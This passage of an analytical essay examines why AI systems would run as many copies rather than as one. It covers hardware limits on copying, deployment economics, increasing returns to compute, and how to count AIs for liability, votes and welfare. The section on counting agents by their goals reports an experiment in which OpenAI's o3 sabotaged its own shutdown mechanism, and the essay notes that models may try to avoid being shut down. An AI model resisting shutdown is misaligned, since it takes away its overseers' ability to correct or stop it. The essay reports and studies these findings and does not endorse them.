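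An AI would die with its hardware only if it had learned on that hardware and nobody held a usable original elsewhere. So far, such systems exist only as small demonstrations. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest programmable analogue arrays store about a million weights, and a chip with several arrays stores fewer than 100 million. A model with a hundred billion weights would therefore fill more than a thousand chips.

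### Living neurons and quantum states

Cultured neurons are a better example of an uncopyable computer. Ororbia and Friston cite cultures that learned to play the video game Pong. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer containing living human neurons. The company says the neurons can survive for up to six months.

A laboratory can copy a culture's cell line, growing conditions, electrode software and recorded signals, but not the connections the culture formed while learning. No instrument can read the strength of every synapse in a living culture or write those strengths into another. Growing a second culture from the same cells doesn't solve this, because genetically identical cells can respond differently to the same input, as Ulmann and colleagues note of microbes. No known law of physics forbids copying the connections, but nobody is close to doing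 it.

But these systems do far less than language models. The biologists who contributed to Ulmann and colleagues' review see biological computing as a specialised technology for uses inside living systems, such as sensing chemicals or controlling a therapy.

Quantum states are the one case where physics forbids copying outright. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose a machine could copy 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so given the combination, the machine would produce a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two separate copies of the combination would instead be a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩. These agree only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every possible state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

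In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson speculated about whether human choices might depend on quantum states that nobody could copy. If so, no one could duplicate a person exactly or predict everything the person would do. He contrasted brains of this kind with digital programs, which anyone can copy and run again.

The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown quantum states. Someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again, and a typical quantum machine-learning system stores its trained settings as ordinary numbers. An uncopyable quantum AI would have to store what it had learned in a state that nobody knew how to recreate. Its owner could move it by quantum teleportation, which destroys the original state, but could not copy it. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 store their weights in ordinary bits, which can be copied.

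### Barriers that people impose

Most obstacles to copying today's models are legal or commercial. A company may keep its weights secret, encrypt them, release them under a restrictive licence, or lock them to approved chips. Some locks use a part that cannot be physically copied, called a "physical unclonable function". This is a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give each chip its own fingerprint, and software can be written to decrypt the weights only on a chip with the right fingerprint.

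These measures determine who may copy the model. The model is still a string of bits, and whoever controls the key can authorise another chip to run it. A company with secret weights can run as many instances as it has hardware for, so secrecy affects who owns the copies much more than how many there are. A legal cap would limit the number of instances directly, but a government could raise or repeal it, unlike the physical limit that the no-cloning theorem describes for unknown quantum states.

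An outsider who can send a model questions can also partly get around these barriers by distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Several developers forbid this in their terms of use. The result is an imperfect imitation, with the losses described above, but the outsider doesn't need the weights to make it.

An owner could make a digital AI nearly uncopyable by locking the only copy of its weights inside one chip and destroying every key and backup. Few owners would have a reason to do this, because the AI would then be as vulnerable as Hinton's mortal machines without having their energy savings.

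### AI that keeps learning

Current models normally have fixed weights, but future ones may keep changing theirs as they work. After a year, such an AI would differ from the file its developer released, and someone might conclude that it had become a unique individual that nobody could copy.

An AI whose weights change as it learns can still be copied if it runs on digital hardware, because the weights are still bits. The owner can pause the AI and save them along with its context, its notes and any record that its learning procedure keeps, much as ByteDance saves its training runs. A copy made from this saved state would have the year's experience that a copy of the original weights would lack.

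Continual learning, however, would make copies harder to store and run. If each of a thousand agents had altered all its weights, the owner would have to store a thousand files of 200 gigabytes and could no longer run the agents together from one shared set of weights. With small add-ons like those of Li and colleagues, each agent could instead change only a set of added weights equal to 1% of the model's. Its own file would then be two gigabytes, and all the agents could share the original weights.

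The objection is much stronger for an analogue device that learns continually. Its stored values drift, and what it has learned recently is tuned to its own components, so a saved list of its conductances would only roughly predict how another device would behave.

### What uncopyable AI would need in order to win

The energy savings from mortal devices would have to exceed the cost of teaching each one separately. In the invented example from the first section, training cost a billion dollars and each of 100,000 copies cost 20,000 dollars in its first year. Even if mortal devices cost nothing to build or run, their owner would have to teach each one for less than 20,000 dollars, or one 50,000th of the original training cost, to compete in that first year.

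Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analogue systems could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA A100. Those figures are for running models, but even if the whole cost of training fell by a factor of 140, training each device would still cost about seven million dollars. Wright and colleagues estimate that their fixed analogue hardware could be at least 10,000 times as efficient at running a model, but these are rough calculations about devices that nobody has built.

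Distillation could be much cheaper than training from scratch. Writing the weights of a digital original into each device and adjusting them briefly, as in the experiments above, would be cheaper still. That might well be good business, but the owner would then have an original that could be copied and turned into as many workers as the hardware allowed. As engineers make analogue AI cheaper to deploy, they therefore also make it less mortal.

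Mortal AI has the best prospects in devices with very little power, such as sensors or implants, that have to learn on the spot and that nobody would mind replacing. For broader uses, a commenter on the LessWrong post thought that costs would have to be several orders of magnitude lower than for ordinary chips. Someone would also have to find a learning method that works at the scale of today's largest models without ordinary backpropagation. The savings would also have to outweigh the loss of backups and shared learning, since whatever a device had learned would be lost when it broke.

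Wright and colleagues acknowledge that several waves of interest in analogue computers over recent decades had no widespread commercial impact, though they think this time could be different. Digital chips are also becoming more efficient. Wright and colleagues describe a chip from the startup Taalas with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B wired into its circuits, which reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as a GPU on about a tenth of the power. Meta has released the same weights as a file that people can download and run on other machines.

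## Why there would be many copies and not just one AI

Anyone who has downloaded Llama's weights can run one copy or a thousand. How many they run depends on what another copy costs and how much its work is worth, the subjects of the fourth and fifth premises.

### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the name "train-once-deploy-many" for the pattern described earlier, in which training is a one-time cost and each copy adds a running cost.

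The one-off cost of developing a model is much larger than the cost of its final training run. Developers first test ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and train some models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, which spent about five billion dollars on it in 2024. The estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. These estimates have wide error bars, but making a second copy of a finished model requires none of this spending again.

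Suppose a developer spends two billion dollars to create a model, including failed experiments. Each server costs 60,000 dollars a year to own and 9,000 to power, and runs ten copies (or instances) of the model at once. Each additional copy therefore costs 6,900 dollars a year. With these invented figures, the average cost per copy in the first year falls as the number of copies grows:

| Copies | Development cost per copy | Running cost per copy | Average cost per copy |
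|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000,000 | $6,900 | $2,006,900 |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $6,900 | $206,900 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $6,900 | $26,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $6,900 | $8,900 |
| 10,000,000 | $200 | $6,900 | $7,100 |

Beyond about 290,000 copies, the developer spends more on running the model for a year than it spent on creating it.

Real models also take far more compute to train than to run. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the compute for a single inference, which for a language model means one token, is roughly the square root of the compute for training. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then use about 10^13 per token. A copy that wrote 100 tokens a second for a year would write about three billion tokens and use about 1/3,000 of the training compute. The ratio varies a lot between models, but the rule would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for a year of running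 one copy to take as much compute as training the model.

The premise is least secure when a model puts enormous effort into each answer. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check, such as programs with automatic tests or formal proofs in mathematics. For these, Epoch AI found that a developer can benefit from using up to a million times as much inference compute. A copy that produced answers at the same pace as before would then use some 300 times the compute of the training run each year. But nearly all of that compute would go into generating many attempts and keeping one that works. Each attempt is a separate run of the model, so anyone who works this way is already running many instances.

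Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spends more on compute for developing its models than for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, by the company's estimate. Epoch AI put the company's 2025 compute costs at about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference.

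These figures overstate the fixed cost of the models that customers were using, because a fast-growing company spends most of its R&D budget on its next models. They also understate how much copying goes on, because companies use some of their R&D compute to run copies too, for example to write training data.

### When another copy pays for itself

A copy that costs 6,900 dollars a year to run loses money if nobody has work for it. If its work is worth 30,000 dollars a year, it earns 23,100 dollars after running costs, and the developer needs about 87,000 copies to recover a training cost of two billion dollars within a year. With only one copy, the developer would have to find it a job worth two billion dollars a year. Such jobs may exist, but anyone who had one would probably want more than one copy working on it. A developer who expects to earn back the cost of training therefore has to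 plan for many copies from the start.

Even a laboratory that set out to train just one AI would have an incentive to run many copies of it. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. When training ended, the laboratory would already have the hardware for hundreds of copies. It could use some of the GPUs to train the next model, but running one copy and leaving the rest idle would waste most of the hardware. Other copies could work on different problems or check the first copy's results.

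If the copies did research, the laboratory would also gain by letting them share their findings. It would then have a collective of similar agents, each able to take on whatever role the work required. Shared learning gave humans a similar advantage. Millions of people who learned from one another took control of the planet from the other apes, which no single person was clever enough to do alone.

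Even if a single larger model would be better than many small ones, its owner could copy it too, and would have an even bigger training bill to recover. There is a good reason to train a larger model. A person with a brain twice the normal size might well be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain develop together and exchange far more information than two people can in conversation.

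One instance also can't easily use all the hardware. Because a language model writes one token at a time, adding chips speeds up a single session only to a point. The owner can let the model think for longer, but this also has limits. Epoch AI estimates that, for most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer can make up for about a tenfold cut in training compute. An owner with a million times the compute that one ordinary session needs would therefore do better to use most of it to run other sessions.

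Developers currently have more work than machines to do it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That is about two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute, with R&D included.

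These are averages, and the next copy might earn less than the last. Owners will stop adding copies when the next one would earn less than its hardware and power cost, and a very large number of copies could push the price of their work down to that point. But a company that turns away paying customers for lack of chips hasn't reached that point yet. Anthropic has also committed to spending between 542 and 567 billion dollars on future compute and infrastructure, which would make little sense if it expected to run only a few copies.

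### Why doubling compute can more than double output

An AI's owner can use extra compute to run more copies or to train a better model. Epoch AI argues that doing both brings increasing returns, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the total compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the amount of work it does. The derivation needs two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, so for some function g,

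f(T, I) = g(T) · I.

The other is that training and inference can substitute for each other at a steady rate. If a developer divides training compute by any number x, multiplying inference compute by x^c keeps output the same:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work. If c is 2, it needs a hundred times as much.

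Because x can be any number, we can set it equal to T. The second equation then becomes f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c), which equals g(1) · I · T^c by the first equation. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I · T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, which is 4 when c is 1.

In Epoch AI's example, a developer starts with 10^26 operations for training and the same for inference. Doubling either one doubles output and raises total compute by half, while doubling both quadruples output and only doubles total compute. A human economy can also get increasing returns, because more researchers find better ways to use everyone's labour. But it can't duplicate its best workers, whereas an AI developer can both improve its AI workers and copy them.

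The formula also gives a reason not to use all the compute for training, since even a superb model would do very little work for the money if its owner hardly ran it. For a fixed total T + I, output is highest when T = cI. If c is 1, the owner should divide compute equally between training and inference, and if c is 0.5, two thirds should go to inference.

The number of copies can grow more slowly than output. If compute per token rises with the square root of training compute, doubling both training and inference compute allows only about 1.4 times as many copies, though each copy does more.

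### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The value of c is uncertain, but Epoch AI suggests it is about 1. Its earlier study of particular techniques found that a tenfold saving in inference compute typically required 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which implies a c between 0.5 and 1. Even at 0.5, doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by about 2.8, so returns still increase.

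Substitution also works only over a limited range, often a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand at most. For example, a model can't recall an obscure fact that its training never covered, however much extra thinking it does. But the argument only requires substitution to work near the developer's existing ratio of T to I, because doubling both keeps that ratio the same. Even this will fail eventually, because no program can write an original token with much less than one operation, and at some point more training stops helping with a given task. The increasing returns therefore end after some number of doublings.

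Assuming stable prices is a simplification, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If output quadrupled and the price fell by three quarters, the owner would earn no more than before, though four times as much work would still get done.

The weakest assumption is that output rises in proportion to the number of copies. This is nearly true for separate jobs, such as preparing 10,000 tax returns for 10,000 customers, but much less true when copies work on one project, because some steps have to wait for others and several copies may make the same discovery.

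Suppose that, because of such problems, output rises only as (I · T^c)^a, with a less than 1. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies output by 2^(a(1 + c)). If c is 1 and a is 0.7, doubling only the number of copies raises output by about 62%, while doubling both kinds of compute multiplies it by about 2.6. When c is 1, returns to increasing both together are increasing as long as a is above one half. The fifth premise doesn't require increasing returns, since an owner gains from another copy whenever its work is worth more than it costs to run.

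Epoch AI also applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AIs make computer chips. Each new chip goes to either training or inference. As training compute accumulates, the AIs become better at making chips, so the stock of chips grows at an ever faster rate. Epoch AI calls this a toy model. Its chips never wear out, and it keeps the doubtful assumption that output is proportional to the number of AI workers.

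### Many copies and many models

A population of a million AI agents could consist of a million copies of one model, or of a few copies each of many different models. Copying is cheap, which explains why one model could have many copies, but many different models would exist only if many developers paid for training, or one developer paid for it many times.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will be trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first such model in its data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gives 528.

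This count includes a model only if it had its own large training run. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting every modified version would give a much larger number, though many of those versions would be closely related.

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Most of the models above either threshold will be well behind the leaders by the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models in 2030 to have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one.

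Even the highest of these projections is much smaller than the number of copies. If ten million concurrent agents ran on 528 models in equal numbers, each model would have about 19,000 instances. An equal split is unlikely, so the most popular models would have far more.

R&D costs tend to limit the number of developers, but latecomers don't have to repeat all of the work. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked for the leaders can skip many of the failed experiments. MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on R&D compute in a year, compared with OpenAI's five billion. It may have saved money by learning from Claude's answers, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. However, there is little evidence that catching up is cheap. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but it spent about the same share of its R&D compute on final runs as OpenAI did.

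Catching up matters more when a model's weights are open, because every user can run copies of the model and train new versions. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber security. The UK government's AI institute puts that lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

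### If one developer takes a decisive lead

Many people who discuss advanced AI imagine a single system that surpasses all the others. AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and the leader might then buy up the available chips, undercut its rivals, or stop them by force.

Anthropic takes at least the first step of this scenario seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

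At the end of 2025, no developer was close to dominating AI compute. Epoch AI counted five laboratories at the frontier. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and all five together probably used less than half. That could change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. But research could get harder as fast as AI gets better at it, and then a lead would not keep growing.

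If one developer wins outright, there might be only one important model, but that developer would have more hardware than anyone else and could run more copies. Its lead would probably depend on copying, because a developer automates its research by running thousands of AI researchers at once. Having a single dominant model would therefore mostly affect who controls the copies.

The objection is stronger if the AI itself is in charge. Such an AI might run only one instance for fear that a copy would develop different goals from its own experience and become a rival. But then most of its hardware would have to run simpler software or sit idle, and a fault in the one instance could stop everything. It could instead run copies for short periods, check their work, and replace them with fresh ones from the original weights. A lone AI is possible in this scenario, but it would have to be unusually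 wary of its own copies.

### If nobody outside can use the model

A government might forbid a developer to release a powerful model, or the developer might keep it private. This would remove the copies that serve customers, but the developer would still have its own uses for the model. Anthropic already uses most of its compute for R&D, and a model too dangerous to sell could still write code, run experiments and generate training data.

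Restricting an AI to internal use could well reduce the number of copies. Epoch AI notes that developers try to make publicly available models cheap to run, and might give internal versions much more compute per answer. The same hardware would then run fewer, more capable copies. A developer without customers would also lose the revenue that pays for chips. Even so, a company that had been running a million copies could still run ten thousand with a hundredth of its former capacity, or a thousand if each used ten times as much compute.

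Open models stay in circulation even when closed ones are restricted. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack. Someone who wants more attacks can pay for more runs without any developer's permission.

### If the copies work as one system

Ten thousand copies could share a memory, take instructions from one planning program and work toward one goal. Someone might then object that they are only one AI running on many machines.

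Counting 10,000 running instances as one AI may be reasonable, depending on what the count is for. It makes no difference to the fourth and fifth premises, because the owner still pays for the instances' hardware and power and still gets their combined work. The instances would also remain separable, unlike the parts of one model. If a network failure split them into two groups of 5,000, both groups could keep working, whereas a model spread over eight chips normally stops when it loses one.

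## What counts as one AI

A figure for the number of AIs is meaningless without a stated unit, because 10,000 cooperating instances can be counted as 10,000 AIs or as one.

Suppose a company uses one set of weights to serve 1,000 sessions at once. Members of the public are using 900 of them for unrelated chats. An insurance firm has the other 100, which all read from and write to one memory store. Ten of those 100 are building a new claims system, with one coordinating the other nine, and the remaining 90 have separate tasks.

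| Unit | Number of AIs | What the count combines |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 1 | All 1,000 sessions |
| Shared memory | 901 | The insurance firm's 100 sessions |
| Shared goal | 991 | The ten sessions on the claims system |
| Session | 1,000 | Nothing |

The count also depends on the period it covers. If the company keeps 1,000 sessions running around the clock and the average session lasts ten minutes, it runs 144,000 sessions a day.

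Some philosophers would count personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses conversations that push a model out of its usual role as a helpful assistant and into a malicious character with opposite values. Suppose this happens in 20 of the 900 chats. The 1,000 sessions have then contained 1,020 minds if every change of persona starts a new mind, but only two if a persona is a single mind wherever it appears.

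*Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) argues that much of the literature assumes an answer about identity but has no framework for counting. It proposes four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that people feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour even if they have never heard of a runtime session. That is enough for a conversation, but it wouldn't help a court decide which sessions to blame for a loss.

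### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues want a way to count AIs that courts could use. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting agents with stable, coherent goals. With thin identity alone, a court could hold the insurance firm liable for what its sessions did. Arbel and colleagues think this would often fail to prevent harm, because the firm can't foresee or monitor every decision its agents make. A penalty that set back an AI's goals could deter it directly, whether or not it was conscious, but only if the penalty fell on the right agent.

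They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences while Betty keeps the proceeds. A court should treat the twins as two agents if they are indifferent to each other, and should punish both if they share a goal.

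Arbel and colleagues count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The idea comes from Locke, who held that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states typically do. For legal purposes, behaviour is enough, so a group of sessions counts as one agent if it acts as though it were pursuing one consistent set of goals.

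This criterion is hard to apply to the 1,000 sessions. The count of 991 depends on treating each session's task as its goal. If every session wants users to get help and doesn't care which session provides it, all 1,000 share a goal and the count falls to one. If each wants to be the one that helps, the count rises to 1,000, and even the ten on the claims system could become rivals. Philosophers call this last kind of goal indexical. An example is wanting to climb Kilimanjaro yourself, which a friend's climb wouldn't satisfy.

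There is a little evidence about which kind of goal models have. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 trials. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. When the prompt added that the machine held the model's only copy, all the models that had already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-concern to their copies. That may be right, but changing a prompt's wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

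They also admit that thick identity remains unsolved, for six reasons. The bundles are hard to find in a swarm of copies, and models from different companies can work as one team. An owner can replace an agent's weights, prompt and context bit by bit until nothing original remains. Some instances last for minutes and others for years. A copy may have only part of the original's memory, and it may be unclear which of two copies is the original. Finally, outsiders have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

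### A legal container for many sessions

Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a way to avoid counting minds. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key and could issue more limited tokens to other AIs.

The insurance firm could put its claims project in an A-corp. The coordinating session would hold the key and might give one session a token to read records and another a token to spend up to $100. A supplier would check the token against a public register and wouldn't need to know whether the session had existed the day before. Whatever a session did with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't blame a rogue session.

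Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to turn into coherent agents without anyone designing them that way. AIs need money and compute for almost any goal, and a manager who gave wide powers to a session with different goals could lose both. Managers would therefore share control only with AIs they trusted, and A-corps with careless managers would go broke. This prediction relies on an analogy with human firms, but human firms face similar pressures and still contain departments that work against each other. An A-corp might therefore be suitable to sue even if it doesn't act as a coherent agent.

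The proposal has other limits, several of which Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. AIs may misjudge one another's goals, or even their own. A session may care about its own survival as well as the A-corp's, so the A-corp structure doesn't fully settle what counts as shutting an AI down. The public register doesn't exist yet. Voluntary adoption would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to use A-corps for public-facing actions.

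The problem of the twins could also recur among A-corps. If copies of one model ran fifty A-corps and shared a goal, they could put risky work into an A-corp with few assets and keep the profits in the others. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, though they would let courts pursue the human owners of an A-corp with too little capital. That would help if one person owned all fifty, but if each had a different owner, the court would have to find out whether the copies shared a goal, which is the question the A-corp was designed to avoid.

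### One act of copying under three sets of rules

People can agree on everything that happened inside the computers and still disagree about how many parties there are. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter show this with a simulation in which sixteen providers plan routes for eight customers, who post 64 tasks and set aside payment in advance. The simulation adds sixteen exact copies of the providers' planning skill, then runs the same tasks under three sets of rules.

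Under the first set of rules, each copy becomes a new supplier that owns its skill, takes on tasks and collects the fees. Under a licensing rule, the original provider owns the copied skill, and a temporary executor with no account performs each task and then disappears. The copy is not a participant. Under a succession rule, the copy becomes the original's successor, which owns its skill and inherits the original's standing commitment but not its account balance. Each task creates one duty that the whole lineage shares, and whichever member does the work collects the fee and frees the others from the duty.

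| | New supplier | Licensed skill | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic participants, including customers | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary executors | 40 |
| Owners of a planning skill | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Who owes the work | The supplier with the task | The temporary executor | The whole lineage, jointly |
| Who collects the fee | The supplier with the task | The original provider | The member that did the work |

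The technical events were identical in all three runs, down to the routes and completion times.

Suppose someone copies a provider that owes 500 credits and has promised to plan ten more routes. The original still owes the money whichever rule applies, but the rules differ on who owes the routes. If the copy is a new supplier, the original alone owes them. Under the licence, ten temporary executors owe one route each. Under succession, the original and the copy both owe the routes, though the customer still gets only ten.

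The simulation shows that all three sets of rules are consistent enough to run, but not which works best. It didn't test difficult cases, such as a shared duty that nobody performs, because every task succeeded and every account started at zero.

### Pausing, moving, duplicating and diverging

Suppose an agent is paused on Friday and resumes on Monday from a complete record, with the same weights. It did no work over the weekend, so it shouldn't count toward the workforce for those days. Its contracts should still bind it, though, because otherwise an owner could cancel an agent's debts by pausing it.

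Moving a session to another machine makes little practical difference, but counting by hardware would turn one conversation into three AIs if its replies came from three data centres. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead identifies the AI with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. A forum post about this view, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is one cart even though machines around the world maintain it.

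As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token. When a session moves to a new server, that server usually has to recalculate these results from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the same model will recreate almost the same internal states. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had settled on "rabbit" before it wrote the first word. If the session had moved in the middle of the line, the new server would have reconstructed that plan too. One could say either that a single instance continues or that a new one begins with a reconstructed past, and Beckmann and Butlin leave this open.

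If a different model takes over a conversation, it reads the same transcript with different weights, so it might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has probably taken over, while Chalmers holds that the same one continues. If an agent pauses on Friday and resumes on Monday with a newer model, Beckmann and Butlin would probably count two minds, while Chalmers would count one, as would a client waiting for the work.

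Duplicating an agent causes more trouble. If an agent agrees to translate a 200-page manual for $2,000 and its owner duplicates the agent after page 100, both agents will remember making the promise, but the client ordered one translation and should pay one fee. A shared duty like the one in Gurney and Morstatter's succession rule handles this well. An A-corp would too, because it would hold the contract no matter how many agents did the work.

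Suppose also that page 50 reveals a trade secret. Both agents have the same record of writing it, so neither can blame the other. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did. Two related instances can be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 70, so they might reasonably share rights and responsibilities.

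Over the next year, one copy keeps translating honestly while the other learns to pad its invoices, which the honest copy couldn't have prevented. The sensible rule is that both are responsible for what happened before the split, and each is responsible only for its own actions afterwards, unless they kept working together. The lineage that matters here starts with the running agent that made the promise, so the public's 900 chats inherited none of the insurance firm's contracts, even though they descend from the same weights as the firm's sessions.

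### Whether instances or lineages matter

Writers disagree about whether separate sessions of one model are separate minds, if they are minds at all. Beckmann and Butlin set out the case for counting each session, or instance, separately. Within a conversation, a model constantly draws on the results it stored for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 101 tokens uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, and some of the information they carry works like a belief or an intention. No such information passes between conversations. Models also behave so differently from one conversation to the next that no single set of beliefs and desires fits every conversation.

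The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even one conversation has too little continuity, since only the transcript and the similar weights connect its steps. He considers the lasting character an illusion, and Keeling and Street (2026) call people who hold this view illusionists about characters. Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch with the 64,000 links. This is a good reply to the claim that only the transcript connects the steps, though it doesn't show that anything is conscious.

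Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that one mind exists in many sessions at once. Suppose a user becomes attached to a character called Aura, loses the account, and prompts the same model to produce that character again in a new conversation. It seems natural to say the user has recovered Aura, to some extent. On this view, the mind is the machinery in the model that produces the character, which every session can use. One mind could then believe a piece of news in one conversation and its opposite in another. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people also believe different things at different times, because they have had different experiences.

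The disagreement is about whether memory or character makes a mind the same mind. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. This fits the translators well, because they have the same character on the day of the split, but from then on something can go badly for one and well for the other.

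### Votes, benefits and welfare

If AIs ever had political rights, the definition of one AI could decide elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. If each session counted as one AI, 1,000 sessions could easily decide a close vote among 10,000 people, and their owner could open another 1,000 before voting ended.

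One vote per set of weights would be no safer, because an owner could change a few weights and register a new model. One vote per lineage would close that loophole, but two copies that had run separately for decades would have to share a vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, even with the same moral status. Otherwise a party could gain a million votes by illegally making a million supporters.

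Bostrom and Shulman raise the same problem for a universal basic income. If a copy costs 6,900 dollars a year to run, the invented figure from the previous section, then a basic income of 10,000 dollars a year per copy would yield a profit of 3,100 dollars a year on every extra copy, even one that did nothing useful.

What counts as one AI also matters for welfare, if AIs have any. The forum post *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that every conversation has its own welfare subject with a view that focuses on the base model. If the company ends all 1,000 sessions but keeps the weights, then on the first view 1,000 subjects may have ceased to exist, and on the second, none. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that this will reassure a model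 only if the weights are what it cares about.

What we count as one AI may affect the total amount of suffering less than it affects the number of deaths. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. They also allow that one subject could have the same experience many times. So if each of 1,000 sessions involved an hour of distress, the total could be 1,000 hours whether the sessions belonged to 1,000 minds or to one.

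### Which unit to use

To measure labour, count the sessions running at the same time. A count of one set of weights would hide 1,000 workers.

Counting the sets of weights shows how far a flaw could spread. A fault in the weights could affect all 1,000 sessions, so having many sessions provides little protection. A false note in the insurance firm's memory store could mislead only 100 sessions, and a bad instruction from the coordinator only nine.

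For assigning responsibility, the unit to count is the lineage, traced back to the running agent that made the promise or caused the harm. The human owner should be identified as well. If each session counted as a separate AI, an agent could escape its debts by ending one session and starting another. If all copies with the same weights counted as one AI, the copies chatting with 900 strangers would be answerable for an insurance firm's contract.

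## How many copies could run

If each session counts as one worker, the size of an AI workforce is the number of sessions running at once. The maximum is the computation the hardware can do per second divided by the computation each session needs per second. Outsiders seldom know either figure for a leading model, but they can make a first estimate from its training run.

### Estimating from the training run

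Lukas Finnveden explained the method in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of these run the model forward to predict the next token, and the other four calculate the gradient. Running the finished model takes only the two forward operations, so hardware that can train on one token can generate three in the same time.

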